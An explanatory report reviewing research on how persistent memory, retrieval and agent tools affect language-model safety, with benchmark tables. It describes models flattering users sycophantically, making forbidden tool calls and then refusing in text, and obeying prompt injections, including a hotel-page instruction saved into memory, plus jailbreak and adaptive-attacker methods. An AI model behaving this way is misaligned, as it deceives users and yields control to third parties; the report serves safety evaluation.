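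The third piece of evidence is that adding memories moved Qwen3-8B's hidden states for harmful questions towards those for harmless ones. As with Park and colleagues' probe, this is a correlation, and adding any friendly text to the prompt might cause the same shift.

Finally, they had the system look for memories that might excuse a request and add a reminder not to use them that way. GPT-4o-mini's success rate with MemOS fell from 28.7% to 19.6%, below its 23.1% with no memory. The same happened with MemU. If the reminder only cancelled the effect of memory, the rate should have stayed near 23.1%. The instructions for writing the reminder also call for refusing harmful requests in general, so it probably worked partly as an ordinary safety prompt.

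One of the paper's own examples fits the explanation badly. When a user asked how to rewire a pottery kiln to melt identifying marks off metal, GPT-4o-mini refused without memory but offered suggestions when it had memories about hiking, biking and camping. Those interests don't seem to justify the request. Perhaps the memories just made the exchange feel like a chat between friends.

The missing control would give the model another user's memories, or irrelevant text of the same length. If the success rate rose just as much under that control, the stored profile would not be what makes the request look legitimate.

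Personal information doesn't always make a model less safe, though. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested models on AgentHarm, a set of multi-step tasks that a model carries out with tools. Some runs began with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes reading, films and travel. The biography generally lowered the scores for completing harmful tasks and increased refusals. DeepSeek 3.2 was among the models that improved, although memory had roughly tripled its failure rate on most PS-Bench frameworks.

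The biography also made models worse at harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's score on these fell from 59.5% to 50.7%, and to 44.6% when the biography also included "I have a mental health condition." Yildirim put the biography in the user's message, with no memory system involved, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that the effect of personal context depends on its content, its place in the prompt and the task. There is good evidence that memory can raise failure rates for the PS-Bench models, but the explanation is still a hypothesis.

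### Irrelevant details and too much agreement

PersistBench measures two failures that have little to do with harmful requests. The first is cross-domain leakage, where a memory about one part of the user's life distorts an answer about another. For example, an answer about back pain might bring up the user's divorce. The second is sycophancy, or agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth. In the sycophancy tests, the question has an objective answer, but the memory contains a belief, identity or claim of expertise that the model may defer to.

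Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models using the list design, with 4 to 16 memories in the system prompt. They used 200 cases for each type of failure and another 100 in which a good answer needed the memories. A language model graded the answers. For leakage and sycophancy, each model answered each case three times and failed it if any answer was bad. That rule raises the failure rates considerably, so the table also gives the rate for a single answer.

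| Failure rate (%) | Leakage, one answer | Leakage, any of three | Sycophancy, one answer | Sycophancy, any of three | Failed to use helpful memories fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5 | 4 | 36 | 59 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 18 | 76 | 87.5 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 13 | 69.5 | 88 | 53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5 | 59.5 | 95.5 | 100 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 86 | 99 | 100 | 5 |
| Median of 18 models | 28 | 53 | 87 | 98 | 16.5 |

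These figures don't estimate how often users meet such failures, because the researchers used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then tried the most effective ones on other models. This second step alone raised leakage by about 15 points. The grader was also stricter than a human annotator. In a check of 52 answers, it flagged 25 as leaks and the annotator flagged 20.

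The benchmark is better evidence that memory causes the failures, because it includes the control that PS-Bench lacks. In a sample of 50 cases, the researchers kept the questions but replaced the memories with ones from other cases. Sycophancy rates, which had ranged from 59% to 100% across models, fell to between 6% and 42%. In a separate test of five models with no memories at all, sycophancy averaged about 30%. So the models are somewhat sycophantic even without memories, and each case's original memories make them much more so.

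GPT-4o's low leakage is less impressive because it also failed to make full use of helpful memories in 53% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked only slightly more and almost always used helpful memories, so a model can use its memory well without leaking much. However, even Opus 4.5 was sycophantic in most cases.

### Sorting the memories by subject

One possible fix is to keep the memories but arrange them differently. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort each user's memories under headings such as health, finance and employment. They then ran PersistBench on seven models, replacing the plain list with the sorted one.

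The best version let the sorting model create up to two new headings. It reduced leakage on all seven models, by 8.8 percentage points on average from a starting rate of 56.2%. DeepSeek-V3.2's leakage rate fell from 69% to 55%. Failures to use helpful memories also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. Sorting adds little overhead, but about half the leakage cases still failed, and the sycophancy rate stayed at around 95%.

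Telling models in the system prompt to ignore memories unless they were clearly necessary worked better against leakage, which averaged 28.1%, but failures to use helpful memories rose to 31.6%. Combining this instruction with sorting lowered both figures slightly, to 25.4% and 30.7%.

Switching to a searchable store can reduce leakage much further, but mostly by withholding memories. Pulipaka and colleagues included only memories whose similarity to the question passed a threshold. At the strictest setting, leakage fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the models failed to use helpful memories properly in 97% of cases.

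### When memory could make answers safer

Some answers are dangerous only for particular people, such as a strict diet plan that may be fine for most users but harmful to someone with an eating disorder. The claude.ai prompt's rule against giving such users exact diet figures works only if signs of the disorder are in the model's context. If the user mentioned those signs only in a conversation last month, the rule works only if persistent memory adds them to the current context.

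In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", a feature it built to carry signs of risk from earlier conversations into later ones. It reported that safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how often the model still fails. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, which could lead the model to treat a user as dangerous when they aren't.

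Independent evidence comes from studies that put the user's background directly in the prompt. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), researchers rated health and financial advice from three models. For highly vulnerable users, adding details about their circumstances raised the safety score from 3 out of 7 to almost 4, still below "moderately safe".

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) reports larger gains for eight models that handle both images and text. Their scores rose on all five measures when they had information about the user's background. However, one measure is how well the answer fits the user, and a model without any information about the user can hardly score well on that.

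These results are compatible with PS-Bench because the two measure different failures. Knowing that a user is depressed could lead a model to give gentler advice about work, and also to answer a question about suicide methods when it should refuse. An operator that adds memory needs to test for both effects.

### Instructions that outlast the session

Without memory, a prompt injection normally loses its influence when the conversation ends, but memory can preserve it. Suppose the booking assistant reads a hotel page with a hidden instruction to remember that the customer always wants this hotel chain. If the software saves that as a preference, it will look like something the customer said, and later sessions will load it even if the hotel has since corrected its page.

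The memory design affects how often the instruction returns. A list includes it in every conversation, while a store retrieves it only when a message resembles it, so a stored instruction may go unnoticed for months and then appear when the customer plans a trip.

This changes how to count failures. Let w be the chance that the software saves the instruction, and p the chance that the model obeys it in any one later session. If sessions are independent and nobody deletes the entry, the chance that the model obeys it at least once in n sessions is:

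w × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

With invented values of 10% for w and 5% for p, testing one later session would give a failure rate of 0.5%, but the rate over 50 sessions is 9.2%. A low rate in one session therefore doesn't mean the risk is low if the entry stays in memory, and preventing the software from saving the entry matters more than a single-session test would suggest. How often models obey injected instructions depends heavily on their tools.

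Guo and colleagues suggest that a similar process could happen without an attacker. If the software saves an exchange in which the model gave a harmful answer, the saved exchange may make another harmful answer more likely. They did not measure this, and PersistBench excludes injected memories. To test for either problem, a red team would have to plant the text in one session and look for its effects in later sessions on the same account.

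## Does retrieval make answers less safe?

Retrieval searches text that other people wrote, such as company manuals, an encyclopedia or the web, while memory systems search text about the user. In most experiments, models answered harmful questions more often when given retrieved documents. The increase is largest when the documents contain the dangerous information. The evidence on harmless documents is mixed, and their effect seems to depend on the model and the kind of question.

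Operators add retrieval to a model, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), because answers based on good documents contain fewer errors. Fewer errors do not necessarily make the answers safer.

### Harmful answers from harmless documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without retrieval. The questions are direct, with no jailbreak, and cover 16 categories, including malware, fraud and tailored financial advice. With retrieval, each model received the five best matches from a keyword search of 20 million English Wikipedia passages, along with instructions to answer only from those. Without it, the model received instructions to use only its own knowledge.

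Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, graded the answers. Its grades matched those of a second automatic judge 85% of the time. Refusals are easy to grade, so grading errors probably affect the results with retrieval more than those without, though they could raise or lower the measured rates.

Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. The table shows six of the eleven, including some exceptions.

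| Unsafe answers (%) | No retrieval | Documents judged safe | Documents judged unsafe | All questions with retrieval (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 | 12.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 | 2.9 |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 | 38.8 |

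The last column combines the two before it. For 94.7% of the questions, none of the five documents contained a harmful answer, and for the other 5.3% at least one did. For Llama-3-8B, that gives:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.48% + 1.67% = 9.15%

An and colleagues report an unsafe rate of 9.2%, so the figures are consistent. Dividing 7.48 by 9.15 gives 81.8%, which matches the share of unsafe answers that they report came from safe documents. Even if an operator had removed every harmful document, the unsafe rate would have fallen only to about 7.9%.

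The difference between 7.9% and 31.5% probably overstates the effect of harmful documents. Most of those documents are about malware, and malware was already one of Llama-3-8B's weakest categories without retrieval.

Gemma-7B became slightly safer with retrieval, but only because it was bad at reading the documents. On harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, it answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%. Most of the other models answered about two-thirds or more correctly and refused fewer than 5%.

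### Could the classifier have missed harmful documents?

The claim about safe documents depends on identifying them accurately. An and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 for this too, and they acknowledge that its accuracy on documents is limited because it was trained mainly on model responses. They added Llama-3-70B as a second judge and counted a document as unsafe only if both flagged it. They then checked the flagged documents by hand and removed false alarms.

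Both corrections lower the count of unsafe documents. The researchers reviewed a sample and found the two-judge method effective, but they don't report how many harmful documents it missed.

The judges would have to have missed many harmful documents to overturn the result. Suppose that truly safe documents have no effect, so Llama-3-8B fails 0.3% of the time with them, and that harmful documents always produce the 31.5% failure rate. For the overall failure rate to reach 9.15%, about 28% of the questions would need to have retrieved a harmful document. The judges found harmful documents for 5.3% of the questions, so they would have missed about four out of five such questions. That seems unlikely for Wikipedia, but the paper doesn't rule it out.

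### Why would a harmless document matter?

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and noticed that models sometimes used harmless facts for harmful purposes. When asked for a guide to escaping the police in a car chase, one model turned a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that retrieve notes on their own past tasks, where a harmless note about lighting something may be dangerous in a different household situation.

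Even when instructed to use only the documents, models added harmful details from their training that did not appear in their answers without retrieval. An and colleagues suspect that retrieval changes the model's role from answering questions to summarizing sources. Safety training taught the model to refuse dangerous questions, but it may not cover summarizing. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) offers much the same explanation.

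The extra text might also weaken the model's safeguards simply by being long, though the two studies differ somewhat on this. An and colleagues found that one document could change a model's behaviour and that more documents generally made it worse. Yu and colleagues found that one document caused most of the change in Llama-3.2-3B, and that up to four rounds of searching, with ten documents each, added little.

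### Separating the explanations

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested these explanations by controlling which documents the model received. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could help answer, and put 346 of them to five open models in four conditions:

- no retrieval
- random articles on harmless subjects, such as climate change and birds
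- on-topic articles that don't contain the answer
- an article that contains all or part of the exact answer

The researchers supplied the articles themselves, so a poor search engine could not make a model look safe. Three safety classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful, and Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether the answer contained the specific information in the reference answer. The table shows the results of Claude's check.

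| Answers with the requested information (%) | No retrieval | Random | On-topic | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 41.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 0.9 | 18.8 | 90.7 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 3.2 | 12.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 2.3 | 17.3 | 82.9 |

The classifiers flagged fewer answers than this, partly because they passed some answers that gave the information with a disclaimer about educational use. But their votes showed a similar pattern. Every model was most harmful when given the exact answer and least harmful when given random articles. With on-topic articles, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as harmful as without retrieval, or less harmful. Phi was slightly more harmful, and Qwen was clearly more harmful.

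Harmful content is therefore the best-supported explanation. An attacker doesn't need to plant it, since all these articles came from Wikipedia.

Length alone is a poor explanation, because the exact-answer condition used only one article and produced the most harm. The random condition is weaker evidence against length than it seems, because in the paper's printed example the random articles total about 8,300 characters, compared with about 33,900 for the on-topic ones.

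The summarizing role can't be the whole explanation either, since models in the random condition had the same instruction to answer from the documents. However, that instruction also let them refuse by saying the documents didn't contain the answer, and many did. This kind of refusal disappears once the search finds a better document, so an operator shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

A narrower version of the role explanation still fits Qwen. Without retrieval, it refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent. With on-topic articles, it replied that they lacked the details, then listed steps anyway. With random articles, it replied only that they lacked the details. Documents about a dangerous subject seem to have made Qwen more likely to use its own knowledge. But it gave the requested information only slightly more often than without retrieval, so many of its additional harmful answers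 may have been less useful to an attacker than they seemed.

An and colleagues found large increases in unsafe answers with safe documents on most models, but Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear increase on only one model in five. Differences in the questions may explain much of this disagreement. RAG-Safety-Bench asks for specific facts, and a document without the fact gives a model little to use. The benchmark leaves out specialized advice and requests to write harmful content, both of which An and colleagues included. In one of their examples, a model wrote a speech promoting climate change denial from an article on how to counter it. Harmless material is much easier to repurpose for a speech than for a chemical formula.

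### Letting the model decide when to search

Many products let the model choose whether to search. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) compared this design with no search and with searching on every request, again using Wikipedia. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 plain harmful requests, Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful answers 14.3% of the time without search, 51.0% when it always searched and 27.3% when it could choose. For the 14B version, the rates were 8.8%, 17.3% and 7.9%, so optional search did not raise the larger model's rate of harmful answers.

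Harmful answers were most common when the model had searched for something unsafe. The search may not have caused them, since a model that looks up how to commit a crime was probably already going to help.

Filtering out unsafe documents barely helped a Qwen-2.5-7B agent that Zhan and colleagues had trained only to answer questions well. Its harmful rate on StrongREJECT fell from 36.3% to 35.2%. This agrees with An and colleagues' finding that harmful documents account for only a small part of the problem, although a filter can also miss some of them. When Zhan and colleagues' training also rewarded safe searches and safe, helpful answers, the rate fell to 0.2%, and the agent answered ordinary questions about as well as before.

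### Is the open web worse than Wikipedia?

Yu and colleagues tested live web search, using DuckDuckGo, on four small open models and GPT-4o-mini. They conclude that safety declines as models gain broader access to outside information. In their tests, refusal rates dropped sharply when models went from no retrieval to Wikipedia, but hardly changed when they went from Wikipedia to the web.

Averaged over the five models and two sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate was 90% without retrieval and 71% with Wikipedia. With the web it was 69% in one agent framework and 72% in the other. Wikipedia and the web gave similar rates, so most of the drop came from turning the model into a retrieval agent, which also changed its instructions. Adding safety reminders to those instructions raised all three retrieval averages to around 80%, recovering roughly half the drop.

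None of these experiments tested a 2026 frontier model. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service, and they urge researchers with internal access to run the benchmark. The older results give some reason to expect smaller effects in better-trained models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unsafe rate rose only to about 1%. A separate project, also called *SafeSearch* (2025), found that agents based on GPT-5 could be both safe and helpful when a search returned unreliable websites, but it tested whether bad pages mislead the model, not whether search makes it answer harmful requests.

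A user who compares an app's answers with search on and off may not isolate the effect of the retrieved documents. In the Claude apps, for instance, turning on search may also change the system prompt.

### Jailbreaks that stop working

Retrieval can also protect a model from attacks that testers developed without it. An and colleagues took harmful questions that Llama-3-8B refused both with and without retrieval, and used the GCG and AutoDAN methods to find suffixes that made it comply. (This is not the AutoDAN that Park and colleagues used.) The suffixes worked well on the model alone, but most failed once the prompt included retrieved documents.

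The researchers then optimized the suffixes with the documents in place. This helped, but the success rate still dropped in the final test because the suffix was part of the search query. Adding it changed which documents the system retrieved, so the prompt no longer contained the same text the suffix was optimized for. In Park and colleagues' notation, the state s now depends on the attack a, so the success rate becomes ASR(m, a, s(a)).

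So retrieval made Llama-3-8B more likely to give unsafe answers to plain harmful questions, but less vulnerable to these optimized jailbreaks. A red team that tested only the bare model would report jailbreaks that fail in the product and miss plain harmful questions that succeed there.

### When correct information helps

Retrieval's main benefit is accuracy. The five models in RAG-Safety-Bench answered less than 10% of harmless questions correctly from memory and more than 80% when given the right article. If a wrong answer could hurt someone, as with a question about medication, better accuracy is also a safety benefit, but tests built from harmful questions don't measure it.

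It is less clear that good documents improve answers to people in distress. *When Retrieval Helps* (Oh, Kim and Choi, 2026) connected a small Gemma model, fine-tuned on counselling conversations, to a collection of 40 public documents on coping techniques, mental-health conditions and crisis response. Searching the collection for every question raised the score for specificity from 3.92 to 3.97 out of 5 but lowered the score for overall quality from 4.15 to 4.12. The share of answers flagged for medical advice rose from 0% to 1%. These differences are too small to mean much by themselves. But constant retrieval also raised the average failure rate on questions designed to provoke unsafe answers.

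Oh and colleagues then made the system search only when a message mentioned a danger such as suicide or abuse, or when a draft answer seemed to need support. On the provocative questions, this version failed exactly as often as the model without retrieval. But it ran a search for only 7.5% of those questions, so most of its answers came from the model alone. The equal failure rate is therefore weak evidence about whether the crisis documents helped the people who needed them.

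## What changes when the model can use tools?

Developers usually call a model an agent if it uses tools (such as a web browser or a program that runs code) in a loop, choosing each step after seeing the last result.

Tools can cause failures in two ways. The model may carry out a harmful request that it would refuse in a chat, or it may follow a third party's instructions in a tool result instead of the user's. There is solid evidence for the second failure. It is less clear that tools make a model more willing to do harm, because few experiments have sent the same request to the same model with and without tools.

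### Jailbreaks inside an agent

Since at least 2024, researchers have worried that models refuse less when they act as agents. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes a test from that year in which Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-4o control of a web browser. The model pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours after people reworded the requests, although it refused the same requests in chat. The paper also cites Wu and colleagues, who forced earlier models to respond through function calls (the structured messages that operate tools) and jailbroke them more than 90% of the time.

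In *Mind the Gap*, a separate paper with almost the same title, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested newer models. They took 50 harmful goals from HarmBench, a standard test set, and kept the ones that each model refused when asked plainly. That left 38 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and 44 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They then attacked the bare models with four rounds of PAIR, one of the attacks that Park and colleagues used. It succeeded on 15 of the 38 goals for GPT-OSS-20B (39.47%) and 22 of the 44 for Gemini (50.00%).

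Next they built a sales assistant for online shops, made of six agents that pass work to one another, run code and search documents. They recorded a normal session and split it into its individual calls to the model, 29 for GPT-OSS-20B and 27 for Gemini. This let them attack the model at each step with the full context it would have had at that point.

They first reused the jailbreaks that had worked on the bare model, without changing them. Added as a user message, these succeeded 57% of the time on average for GPT-OSS-20B and 28% for Gemini. All of these prompts had already worked on the bare model, so the right comparison is 100%, and the agent resisted many of them. Comparing 57% with 39.47% would wrongly suggest that the agent was easier to attack.

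Some of that drop may be due to chance, since a model can refuse a prompt it accepted a minute earlier. In a companion paper on GPT-OSS-20B alone, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) resent prompts that had worked inside the agent, in exactly the same context, and the success rate fell by 50% to 80%. Resending the original jailbreaks to the bare model would have shown how much of the first drop was due to the agent.

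The researchers then ran a new PAIR attack inside the agent, using goals on which the attack on the bare model had failed. The paper's best-known claim, that tool-calling raises the attack success rate by 24% to 60%, comes from this test. Those figures are relative increases, and the absolute difference was nine percentage points for both models. For GPT-OSS-20B, the rate was 37% at steps without a tool call and 46% at steps with one, which is 24% higher. For Gemini, the rates were 15% and 24%, a 60% increase. All of these steps were inside the agent, so the figures don't compare an agent with a bare model either.

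Wicaksono and colleagues also conclude that agents have vulnerabilities that the bare model lacks, because some goals that the attack failed to achieve against the bare model succeeded against the agent. But the attack on the agent had several advantages. It ran for five rounds instead of four, the attacking model could read the agent's context, and it could try each goal at more than two dozen steps. Another five rounds against the bare model might have achieved some of those goals too.

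Their ranking of tools is also doubtful. They call handing work to another agent the riskiest operation, with a success rate of 67% for GPT-OSS-20B, and searching for knowledge the safest, with 27%. But the companion paper gives that 27% as the rate for handing work to the order analyst, which is another agent.

The agent's own prompts greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. In a later version of *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono and colleagues used the step-by-step results to rewrite those prompts automatically. The reused jailbreaks then succeeded 8.2% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B, down from 45.3%, and 6.4% on Gemini, down from 16.7%. The tools were therefore only part of the reason the agent was vulnerable.

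### Refusing after the forbidden call

An agent can do what the user asked and then refuse in its answer. To find out how often this happens, Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. Users asked for data the model was not supposed to access, such as patient records, using a jailbreak in five of the seven scenarios and a plain request in the other two. A program checked the log for forbidden tool calls and searched the final answer for a refusal.

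They repeated the test with three system prompts. The neutral one described the job and told the model to use its tools to help. The second added safety instructions, and the third added instructions to call tools early and often. The table converts their results to failure rates, each based on about 750 runs.

| Runs (%) | Forbidden call, neutral prompt | Forbidden call, safety instructions | Forbidden call, tools encouraged | Forbidden call, then a refusal, neutral prompt |
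|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 5 | 26 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 27 | 84 | 21 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67 | 43 | 76 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 | 62 | 50 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70 | 36 | 75 | 8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 77 | 40 | 85 | 7 |

The clearest case is GPT-5.2, which refused in 266 runs when tools were encouraged but had already made a forbidden call in 211 of them. A red team that read only the answers would have counted all 266 as safe.

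The model may not have knowingly done one thing and said another. The program graded the answer the model wrote after its last tool call, so the model may have fetched the records, seen that they were private and declined to pass them on. In a real hospital the query would still be a breach, but the patient would be better off than if the model had printed the data. The scoring was also strict. The tool descriptions warned that the data was sensitive, and in most of the fields any call to such a tool counted as forbidden.

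Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose their words and their tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly affected the words. That might be true, but the processes are far from fully separate. In their tests, adding a few sentences of safety instructions cut forbidden calls on all six models, by 15 to 42 percentage points.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had low rates of forbidden calls because it often used no tools. With the neutral prompt, it used none in 74% of runs. When they used at least one tool, all six models made a forbidden call in 76% to 89% of runs. DeepSeek's rate unexpectedly improved when it was encouraged to use tools because the share of runs in which it used none rose from 7% to 35%.

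The experiment shows that an agent's final text is a poor guide to its behaviour. Because the experiment doesn't include the same requests with the tools removed, operators can't use it to determine how much the tools themselves raised the failure rate.

### Claude's refusals in chat and as an agent

Anthropic tests whether its models refuse harmful requests in chat, in its coding agent Claude Code, and when they control a computer through its screen and command line. The table shows how often three models failed to refuse or gave harmful help, according to figures Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.

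| Failure (%) | Chat request, API | Claude Code | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 6.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.5 | 10.6 | 18.3 |

All three models failed more often as agents than in chat. Tools may weaken refusals, but the tests also used different requests, and the agent requests may have been harder to recognize as harmful. The chat test covers 16 policy areas, the Claude Code test covers malicious software and similar cyber requests, and the computer-use test covers surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse.

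The choice of requests can have an effect this large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports two tests of the model with coding tools and no extra safeguards. The model failed to refuse 0.7% of malicious requests (one of 150) in the older test and 16.8% of attempts in the Claude Code test. A model's score can also differ between versions of the same test. Opus 4.8 failed 4.9% of the time in the Claude Code test when Anthropic released the model, and 10.6% two months later, after Anthropic had updated the test.

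Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 suggests how tools might weaken refusals. Opus 4.8 was worse than recent models at refusing harmful computer tasks, and Anthropic found it was more willing to start a task without examining the possible intent behind it. For example, it tended to treat a request to collect public data about people as a plain technical job. An agent can begin a harmful task with a step that looks innocent, such as opening a website, whereas a chat model has to decide whether to write the harmful answer.

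Instructions also helped a great deal when the model could use tools. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the Claude Code system prompt with additional instructions, plus a reminder to consider whether each file it read was malicious, failures fell from 16.8% to 0.4%. Its success rate on legitimate and borderline security work rose from 91.8% to 95.6%. All four models in that test improved on both measures, whereas the claude.ai and PsychoSafe prompts reduced harmful answers but increased over-refusal. Anthropic later dropped the reminder about files because it no longer measurably helped.

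### Instructions hidden in tool results

A prompt injection can reach the model through any tool result that a third party wrote, so the attacker doesn't need an account on the product.

Models differ in how susceptible they are to attacks placed in tool results. When Wicaksono and colleagues inserted their jailbreaks as tool results instead of user messages, the average success rate was 40% for GPT-OSS-20B and zero for Gemini. The jailbreaks were requests written for a chat, so these results are weak evidence about attacks designed to look like part of a web page or a file.

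Anthropic tests its models against attackers that keep adapting. It tests coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that learns from failed attacks, and browser use with its own adaptive attacker. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6, first with thinking and then without.

| Successful injections against Opus 4.6 (%), with thinking / without | Attempts | No safeguards | With safeguards |
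|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Coding | 200 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Graphical interface, original attacker | 1 | 0 / 0.3 | not reported |
| Graphical interface, original attacker | 200 | 0 / 7.1 | not reported |
| Graphical interface, stronger attacker | 1 | 17.8 / 20.0 | 9.7 / 10.0 |
| Graphical interface, stronger attacker | 200 | 78.6 / 85.7 | 57.1 / 64.3 |
| Browser, share of all attempts | 1 | 0.3 / 0.5 | not reported / 0.1 |
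| Browser, share of scenarios | 10 | 2.1 / 2.8 | not reported / 0.8 |

The rows with 200 attempts show the share of goals for which at least one attempt worked. The browser rows count only injections the model saw, because a model that never opens the page containing an injection hasn't shown that it can resist it.

The safeguards are mainly classifiers that scan tool results for injections and alert the model when they find one. They aren't strictly blocking layers, because an alert changes what the model reads. Anthropic turns them on by default in many of its agent products, so tests of those products would normally include them.

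### The effect of 200 attempts

In the graphical test with thinking and no safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200. That sounds like a steep rise, but it is smaller than simple probability would predict. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of working, the attacker would succeed within ten attempts with probability

1 − (1 − 0.178)¹⁰ = 86%

and would be almost certain to succeed within 200. The actual figure is lower because the goals were not equally hard. Some gave way easily, and others survived all 200 attempts.

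The tests also seem to have used very few goals. Every 200-attempt figure for the graphical interface is a multiple of one fourteenth, so that test probably had 14 goals, of which the attacker achieved 11 without safeguards and 8 with them. A difference of three goals is weak evidence for the exact size of the safeguards' effect. The coding figures for older models are all multiples of one fortieth, which suggests 40 goals. Zero successes out of 40 is an excellent result, but a true success rate of up to about 7% could still produce it by chance.

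The safeguards cut the attack success rate for a single attempt by almost half, from 17.8% to 9.7%, but the rate for 200 attempts by only about a quarter. An operator who tested each attack once would overestimate how well they work.

The relevant figure depends on how the attacker works. Someone who hides text on a web page may get only one chance with each visitor and never learn whether it worked. But they could open an account on the same product, practise there until they find an injection that works, and then put it on the page. Anthropic points out that a single piece of hidden text can compromise every agent that reads it, so 200 practice attempts may be well worth the effort.

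### Why one model has several failure rates

Red teams call each kind of environment an agent works in a "surface". On the figures above, Opus 4.6 is either perfectly safe or easy to hijack, depending on the surface. VentureBeat was not quite right to describe the result as moving the same attack from a coding environment to a graphical one.

With thinking on, Opus 4.5 had a 0% attack success rate in the original graphical test, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. The 17.8% and 78.6% figures come from that attacker, and Anthropic doesn't mention using a stronger one for the coding test. With thinking on, Opus 4.6 had a 0% rate against the original attacker in the graphical test as well.

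Opus 4.5 is a better model for comparing the surfaces, since attackers sometimes beat it on both. With thinking and safeguards off, their first attempt succeeded 0.7% of the time in both coding and the original graphical test. After 200 attempts, the rates were 17.5% in coding and 28.6% in the graphical test, a small difference given so few goals. Much of the gap between coding and graphical interfaces may therefore come from the attacker.

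The surface probably matters too. A coding agent mostly reads text, while an agent on a graphical interface reads screenshots in which an attacker's message may look like an ordinary dialog box. Attackers can also ask for different actions on each surface, and a model may recognize a malicious command more easily than a malicious click. In Park and colleagues' notation, changing the surface changes both the attack a and the state s, so there is no reason to expect ASR(m, a, s) to stay the same. To isolate the effect of the surface, a tester would have to use equally strong attackers, the same number of attempts and comparable goals on each one. Anthropic doesn't attempt this in its tests.

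Thinking has no consistent effect either. It made Opus 4.6 slightly safer in the browser and graphical tests. But in Gray Swan's benchmark of general tool use, attackers succeeded within 100 attempts in 21.7% of cases with thinking and 14.8% without. Anthropic couldn't explain this, because Gray Swan keeps the test scenarios secret.

Anthropic expects attacks on graphical agents to succeed less often in real use than in its tests, because the test scenarios are simple, the model can always find the injection, and the attacker has optimized its methods against Claude. This is reasonable for a single task, but a busy agent reads many pages, so its user may face more attempts than in any one task.

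### Browser agents and the zero for Opus 5

The browser results show how safeguards can hide differences between models. Anthropic ran ten injections in each of 389 scenarios, and the table gives the share of scenarios in which at least one injection worked with the model's thinking turned off.

| Browser scenarios with a successful injection (%) | No safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Updated safeguards |
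|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Opus 4.5 | 16.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

All three models look about equally safe with safeguards, but without them Sonnet 4.5 failed in 49% of the scenarios and Opus 4.6 in fewer than 3%. An operator who saw only the results for Anthropic's product might choose Sonnet 4.5 for their own browser agent, leave out the safeguards and get a failure rate close to 49%.

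The updated safeguards let slightly more attacks through than the earlier ones, although the difference for Opus 4.6 was only two scenarios. But they raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use. That is probably a good tradeoff for most users, who rarely encounter an injection but would notice constant interruptions.

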